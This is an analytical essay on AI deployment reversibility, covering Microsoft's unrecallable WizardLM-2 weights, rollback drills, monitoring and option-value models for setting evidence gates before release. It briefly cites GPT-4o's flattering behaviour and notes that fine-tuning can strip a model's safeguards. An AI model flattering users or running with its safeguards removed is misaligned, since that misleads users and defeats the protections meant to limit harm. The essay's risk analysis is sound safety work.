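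404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then downloaded the files and uploaded them again to Hugging Face and GitHub, and concluded that nobody could ever effectively remove the model from the internet. The deletion also attracted attention. OctoAI, which ran models on its servers for customers, described Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic. The company had started offering WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it available afterwards.

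The copies still worked because a computer with the downloaded weights can run the model without contacting its publisher or the download page. A model with 140 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 280 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Deleting the page disrupted some legitimate users who hadn't saved the files. The team's other models and datasets also became private, and a post on Hugging Face warned that some demonstrations would stop working. People had been downloading these models more than 100,000 times a month. Software that fetched a model from the page each time it started would fail, but anyone who had saved a copy of a model, including WizardLM-2, could keep using it.

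A publisher can ask websites to remove copies of a model. The websites can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. But changing even one number in the file changes the hash, and people often compress models or train them further before sharing them. Neither the publisher nor a regulator with the legal power to order a recall can reach copies on private computers.

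Removing most of the copies may also achieve very little. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and all but ten delete it, those ten can still use it as much as they like, and any of them can put it back online for everyone. Deleting the same share of copies of an embarrassing photograph would leave its subject much better off, because the remaining copies can't produce new photographs.

Publishing a corrected version has the same weakness, because each person who downloaded the weights has to learn about the fault and choose to install the new version, and anyone who prefers the faulty version won't. By contrast, OpenAI moved every ChatGPT user off the flattering GPT-4o in about a day, whether or not they had heard of the problem. Even a private transfer of weights to one partner gives up some of this control, which is why O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to handle such transfers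 carefully.

### The case for open weights

Once a model's weights are published, users can keep running it even if the publisher withdraws it. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested when it disappeared from ChatGPT could have run it themselves or paid another company to do so. If Fable 5's weights had been published, Anthropic's customers abroad would not have lost the model for 19 days because of an American order. Researchers would also benefit, because a saved copy stays the same, whereas a provider can change a hosted model between experiments without changing its name.

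Published weights give less protection against a model's withdrawal to people who don't keep the files or can't run them. Large models need expensive computers, so most people would use a copy hosted by a company like OctoAI, which could also withdraw it. They would still be better off than if only one company could offer the model, because another could start offering it if one stopped.

Outsiders can also examine a model they have a copy of. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, for example, OctoAI and a testing company called Vijil tested it for toxicity. They gave it 9,900 prompts, many of them written to provoke an offensive reply, and had another model judge the answers. WizardLM-2's pass rate averaged 98.33% across nine categories, compared with 89.46% for Mixtral 8x22B, the model its developers had started from. It did worst on a category of 50 adversarial attacks, failing two.

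OctoAI's table also makes WizardLM-2 look better than an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, by giving the older model an average of 92.93%. That must be a mistake, because none of Mixtral's nine scores is below 95.4% and they average 98.49%. WizardLM-2 therefore scored about as well as a model already in wide use. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and it tested only for offensive text, not for other risks such as helping someone write malware. Still, outsiders could run and publish the missing test for offensive text only because Microsoft's deletion had failed.

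People who have a model's weights can repair it as well as test it. For example, a clinic that uses a downloaded model to translate instructions for patients might find that it sometimes confuses "once a day" with "eleven a day" in Spanish, where *once* means eleven. The clinic could train its copy on corrected examples that week. With a model on a provider's servers, it might have to wait for the provider to agree that the fault was worth fixing.

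But the same training methods can remove a model's safeguards. A blackmailer can train a copy to stop refusing requests for fake nude pictures, just as the clinic trained its copy to stop misreading doses. The publisher can't reach either copy. If it had built in a switch to disable the blackmailer's copy, the clinic would have to worry that the publisher, or a government with power over the publisher, might use the switch on the clinic's copy too. A provider could instead keep the weights and promise customers long access to old versions, but customers would have to trust it to keep that promise.

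How much this matters depends on what the worst user could do with the model. If it only translates letters, the clinic's independence probably outweighs the little harm a criminal could do. But if a model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws as Anthropic says Mythos 5 is, a few malicious users could do enough damage to outweigh the benefit to many clinics. WizardLM-2 seems to have been much closer to harmless, and OctoAI's results suggest that Microsoft lost little by failing to recover it. However, Microsoft didn't have those results when it published the weights, and it could not have recovered the files if the results had been bad.

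## How reversibility should set the evidence required beforehand

Microsoft published WizardLM-2 without the required toxicity test and couldn't get the files back when it noticed. If the model had run only on Microsoft's servers, the company could have switched it off, run the test and switched it on again. Skipping a test can therefore become a permanent problem when the deployment step can't be undone.

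An evidence gate is a set of findings that a provider must have before it takes the next step. The gate should be stricter when the provider can undo less of the step. Economists worked out much of the reasoning for this in 1970s papers about forests and land.

### What an average leaves out

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that pollution studies treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

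Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn which use is worth more only at the start of the second period. Preserving the land now therefore lets the planner choose the better use later. Analysts ordinarily pick the use with the higher average value, which ignores the benefit of choosing after the facts are known. Fisher admits that he has done this himself, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts".

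The benefit that the appraisal ignores is the option value:

Option value = E[max(G, N)] − max(E[G], E[N])

G is the second-period result of going ahead, N is the result of not going ahead, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what planners get if they learn the facts before choosing, and the second is what they get if they choose based on averages. The first can't be smaller than the second, because planners who know the facts can always make the same choice they would have made without them.

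The OECD adds that this value exists only if there is an opportunity to learn more. A provider that delays a launch for six months and learns nothing in that time gains nothing from the delay.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deployment step has a 30% chance of being faulty. In each of two periods, it brings benefits worth 10 if it is sound and does harm worth 20 if it is faulty, counting everyone affected. The provider can take the step now and learn after the first period whether it is faulty, or spend the first period on a pilot that brings no benefits but reveals the same thing.

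The expected value of one period of use is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the step is fully reversible, a provider that goes ahead without the pilot can expect 1 in the first period. In the second, it keeps the step if it is sound and reverses it if it is faulty, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, for a total of 8. Running the pilot first gives 0 in the first period and 7 in the second, for a total of 7, so going ahead is slightly better.

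If the step is irreversible, going ahead is worth only 1 + 1 = 2, while the pilot is still worth 7. Comparing averages would wrongly favor going ahead, because it would value the pilot at 0 + 1 = 1, as if the provider would go ahead in the second period whatever the pilot had found. This leaves out the pilot's option value, which is 7 − 1 = 6.

Most deployment steps are between these extremes, because the provider can reverse them but some harm, R, remains. Going ahead is then worth 8 − 0.3R, which is less than the pilot is worth once R exceeds about 3.3. That is only a sixth of the harm a faulty step does in one period. In this example, skipping the pilot is justified only if a rollback would be nearly complete.

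The same reasoning shows how strict the evidence gate should be. If p is the chance of a fault, going ahead is worth 20 − 40p − pR and the pilot is worth 10 − 10p. Going ahead is better when

p < 10 / (30 + R)

If a provider starts with a 30% chance that a step is faulty, a passed test lowers that chance. The last column of this table shows what share of faulty steps the tests must catch for a pass to bring the chance down to the limit, assuming the tests never fail a sound step.

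| Residual harm R | Highest acceptable chance of a fault | Share of faulty steps the tests must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | None |
| 20 (the same as no reversal) | 20% | 42% |
| 70 | 10% | 74% |
| 970 | 1% | 98% |

R can exceed 20 because the harm may continue long after the second period, as when people misuse a published model for years. If R is 970, tests that miss one faulty step in ten are far too weak, although they would be more than good enough for a step the provider could undo.

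Delay also causes irreversible losses. If a model helps doctors find tumours, a patient whose tumour they miss during the pilot gains nothing from the later launch. The example already includes this loss, since the pilot gives up benefits of 10 whenever the step is sound. If those benefits were 20 per period, an irreversible step taken now would be worth 2 × (0.7 × 20 − 6) = 16, and the pilot only 14. Taking the step now is worth more once the benefits exceed about 17 per period. So irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the benefits lost by waiting are not too large. A provider can reduce the loss by running a pilot that is useful in itself, such as one in the hospitals with the fewest specialists.

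### Two models of AI adoption

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI give conflicting advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the more capable it is, the more damage it does. They suggest that schools might be unable to roll back the use of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

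In this model, people learn about the danger only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up as it becomes more confident.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under their learning rule, the 20% falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

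A better technology should spread more slowly because its damage would grow faster too, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. The 40- and 60-year figures are also only as reliable as their inputs. The 20%, for instance, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

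*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption, so a release at 1% of full scale has a 1% chance of revealing the harm and a full release is certain to reveal it.

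If adoption is reversible, Gans concludes that society should adopt AI fully at once or not at all. Even a pessimist may go ahead. With the numbers from the worked example but a 40% chance of a fault, the first period loses 2 on average, and the second gains 6 because people then know whether to continue. Gans's payoff formula favours going ahead up to a 50% chance of a fault. (The threshold printed in his January 2024 manuscript has a wrong sign. With these numbers and no discounting of the future, it would allow adoption even if harm were certain.)

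If adoption is irreversible, a partial release can be best. With the original 30% chance of a fault, the payoff is highest, at 3.0, when the first release reaches about 58% of full scale. The payoff is 2 for releasing to everyone and 1 for waiting without learning anything.

Gans's table shows how each of the two ways of learning changes the best speed of adoption, compared with no learning. Optimists are people who would adopt AI on what they know now, and pessimists are those who wouldn't.

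| How people learn about harm | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory or as time passes | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

This disagreement predates the debate over AI deployment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting depends on that assumption, as does Acemoglu and Lensman's.

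How long an AI provider needs to discover a fault depends on the fault. A tester could have found Gemini's historically inaccurate images of medieval kings in an afternoon, before release. The flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update became clear after three days of public use. Users' attachment to GPT-4o took longer to form, so testing in its first week could not have measured it.

The most important question is how much a small trial can reveal. In the worked example, the pilot is assumed to reveal everything, which makes it worth 7. Gans assumes that a small trial reveals almost nothing, which is too pessimistic for many faults. Suppose that a new version goes badly wrong in one conversation in 100,000, and that the service has 10 million conversations a day. If the provider sends 1% of them to the new version, the chance of at least one bad conversation is 63% on the first day and 95%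 within three days. Someone monitoring the service still has to notice it, but that is also true after a full release.

### Faults that appear only at full scale

Other harms depend on how many people use a system at once. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A teacher may not notice one pupil using a chatbot for homework, but may stop setting homework if every pupil in the school does so. A trial with one pupil would not reveal that effect.

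This limits what a pilot can show, but a pilot that misses most faults can still be worth running if the step is irreversible. Suppose the pilot in the worked example reveals a fault with probability c. The pilot is then worth 1 + 6c, which is more than the 2 from going ahead with an irreversible step when c is above one in six.

For the faults that remain, the provider can expand access in smaller steps. If a harm appears only above 3 million users, expanding from 2 million to 4 million exposes 4 million people to it, while expanding from 2 million to 20 million exposes 20 million. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited. This advice fits his results for irreversible adoption much better than his results for reversible adoption, where a partial release is never best.

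The provider also has to wait between steps, because some side effects become visible only after enough time, however many people use the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by extending the technology and by waiting, and that can never reduce the scale it has reached. A regulator wants to limit the harm but may not know everything the firm knows, or how far the firm's interests differ from the public's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm may go in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. They leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. Their proof depends on scale being irreversible, so it applies better to published weights than to a limit on messages.

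### When easy rollback encourages careless release

A provider that knows it can easily withdraw a feature may test it less before release. Google released its satellite image editor worldwide at once and removed it the next day. An outside researcher needed only a few obvious requests to find the problem, though this doesn't prove that easy removal made Google less careful.

The danger arises because the provider bears only part of the harm a fault does. Suppose the provider in the worked example keeps all the benefits but bears only a quarter of the harm, so its loss from a faulty period is 5 rather than 20. It is considering a step with a 60% chance of a fault.

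| Value of the step | To the provider | To everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot first | 4 | 4 |
| Go ahead, irreversible | 2 | −16 |
| Go ahead, fully reversible | 5 | −4 |

If the step is irreversible, the provider prefers the pilot, and everyone together gains 4. If the provider can easily reverse the step, it prefers to go ahead, and everyone together loses 4. Better rollback makes the result worse here, even though it makes any given release less harmful.

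It is better to make the provider account for the rest of the harm than to make rollback harder, since faults will still occur and somebody will have to stop them. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a dangerous technology too fast because they ignore part of the expected damage, and consider a tax equal to that part. They also propose a regulatory sandbox, which lets sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely and makes the others wait. Both the tax and the sandbox require a regulator to know roughly how much damage each use could do. Koh and Sanguanmoo designed their cap for a firm that cares too little about harm or gains too much from success, so it also works against carelessness.

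The people in a company who want to launch a feature shouldn't be the only ones who decide how much harm would remain after a rollback. They should also have to show that the rollback works before using it as a reason to test less.

### Rollback claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Most of it concerns why serious faults are unlikely. A rollback claim is that if one occurs anyway, the provider will detect and reverse it within stated times and keep the harm within a stated limit.

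The provider of the document-summarising feature described earlier, whose errors cost users $10,000 a day, might claim that it would detect the fault within two days and switch the feature off within one more, with at most $15,000 of lasting damage. By the exposure formula, three days of errors plus the lasting damage would total at most $45,000. The provider would need separate evidence for the detection time, the shutdown time and the limit on lasting damage.

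**Detection.** The provider can plant known faults in a test version and record how long its monitors take to detect them. Suppose the monitors miss one fault in five, and the provider learns of those faults only from customers' complaints after 30 days. Each missed fault then costs $325,000, even if the lasting damage doesn't grow, and the average cost per fault rises from $45,000 to $101,000. The monitors must also measure something other than what the training rewarded. GPT-4o's user ratings measured what its training rewarded, and they didn't reveal its flattery.

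A timed rollback drill should run from the alarm until the last user has left the faulty version, including the time it takes someone to decide to roll back. Some drills should take place at the busiest hour or at night when the usual decision-maker is asleep. Even if 20 drills in a row finish on time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring that below 5%. The provider must also test the version it plans to restore, because the one OpenAI returned to in April 2025 had some of the same fault.

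**Residue.** A drill on the provider's own servers can't show what would remain elsewhere, so the provider needs a list of everything the feature sends out or saves, such as files, messages, memories and actions in other companies' systems. It can then send out dummy files and try to get them back. If it recovers only 700 of 1,000, it can't claim that it would recover nearly all the private ones. Spending on repair can reduce the evidence required before deployment, which is why Gans compares it to insurance. In the worked example, a provider that cut R from 70 to 20 could accept a 20% chance of a fault instead of 10%.

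The provider also has to check that its control acts on what it has extended. Bing Chat's turn cap directly limited the length of conversations, but X's restrictions on Grok's public account didn't affect Grok's own app. After each drill, testers should try to reach the feature by every route that users have, including the app, website, API, resellers and old links.

Companies' published policies focus more on when to halt a deployment than on how well they could reverse one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 AI developers and finds that nine of them set conditions for halting deployment plans. These conditions mostly concern dangerous abilities that emerge before the company has safeguards for them. The speed and completeness of a rollback are not among the nine elements the paper compares, although individual policies may mention them.

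Good evidence that a deployment can be rolled back is not enough by itself to justify it. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a promise to detect the fault within two days offers little protection, because one user may need only an hour with the model.

### Evidence gates for six kinds of step

The ratings in the table below are inferences from the cases described earlier. Nobody has measured these steps on a common scale, and a particular product could differ from its row. The ratings apply when the provider acts within the first few weeks, except for the partner rating, which applies when partners have already built the model into their work.

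| Deployment step | Exposure time | Precision | Loss to legitimate users | Residual harm | Evidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer use (Bing Chat) | Short | Moderate, as a cap also ends harmless sessions | Low | Low | Tests at the new length and good results at the old limit |
| A new feature (Gemini's pictures) | Short once someone notices | Good if the faulty part has its own switch, otherwise poor | Low at first | Depends on what leaves the service | Attempts at obvious misuse and a drill of the switch |
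| A new model version (GPT-4o) | Days | Poor, as all the changes go back together | Low while people remember the old version | Moderate | Tests of behaviour as well as ability, an old version ready to run, and a first stage longer than faults take to show |
| More users (a public launch) | Days to weeks | Poor unless the provider can tell users apart | Moderate | Grows with the number of people | Results from existing users, with separate figures for vulnerable groups |
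| Partners (Claude at the Pentagon) | Up to months | Good for one partner, poor for its customers | High | Moderate to high | A tested substitute, a suspension clause and a list of resellers |
| Open weights (WizardLM-2) | No reliable end | None | Low, as people keep their copies | Potentially the highest | Independent tests with the safeguards removed, showing that likely misuse is tolerable |

A provider can require little evidence before allowing longer use because, as with Bing Chat, it can gather much of the evidence by raising the limit in small steps. Before adding more users, it needs separate figures for vulnerable people, because an average can hide serious harm to a few.

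A provider can't take back open weights once it has published them, so a rollback claim adds almost nothing to the safety case. The case has to rest on what the provider knows before publication. Its testers should first train the safeguards out of a copy, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same. The provider can collect some of the evidence by offering the model on its own servers for several months, and it can still publish the weights afterwards. The delay hurts clinics and researchers who would benefit from having their own copies, and for a model with modest capabilities that harm may well outweigh the danger of publishing sooner.

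A single launch often combines several of these steps. When a provider releases a new model to the public and to its business partners on the same day, the whole launch should meet the strictest evidence requirement for any of its steps. If the provider releases the model to partners a month later, it can use that month's evidence in deciding on the partner release, which is the harder decision.

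### How a rating gets worse

A step that is easy to reverse in its first week may be hard to reverse a year later, even if nobody changes the software, because users grow attached to the system and partners build it into their own products.

The provider therefore needs to find any fault before people come to depend on the faulty system. In the example of the step with a 30% chance of a fault, assume that reversing it at once would leave harm worth 2. Each month of use adds 1, because more people have arranged their work around the system. Going ahead is better than running the pilot only while the total is below 3.3, so the provider has about 40 days to discover a fault. If that kind of fault usually takes three months to show, the provider should run the pilot, even though the step looks easy to reverse on launch day.

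Partners can slow the decline by making the model easy to replace. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a business that can build AI into its work now, run a pilot or wait. The more modular its software is, the more the business can benefit from later models without paying to rebuild, and above a certain level of modularity it should deploy at once. A pilot beats waiting only if what the business learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The argument is theoretical and Tewari works for an investment firm, but modular software should also make it easier to stop using a faulty model.

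Since the rating changes, a step should have to pass the gate more than once. At launch, a provider can set a date for a second review, early enough that withdrawal is still easy. It should also review the step when use grows faster than planned. If it expected 20 partners in the first three months and has 200 after three weeks, the drill it ran before launch no longer shows how long a withdrawal would take. It could then stop accepting new partners until it has repeated the drill with some of the existing ones. This would keep the problem from growing without taking the model away from current users.
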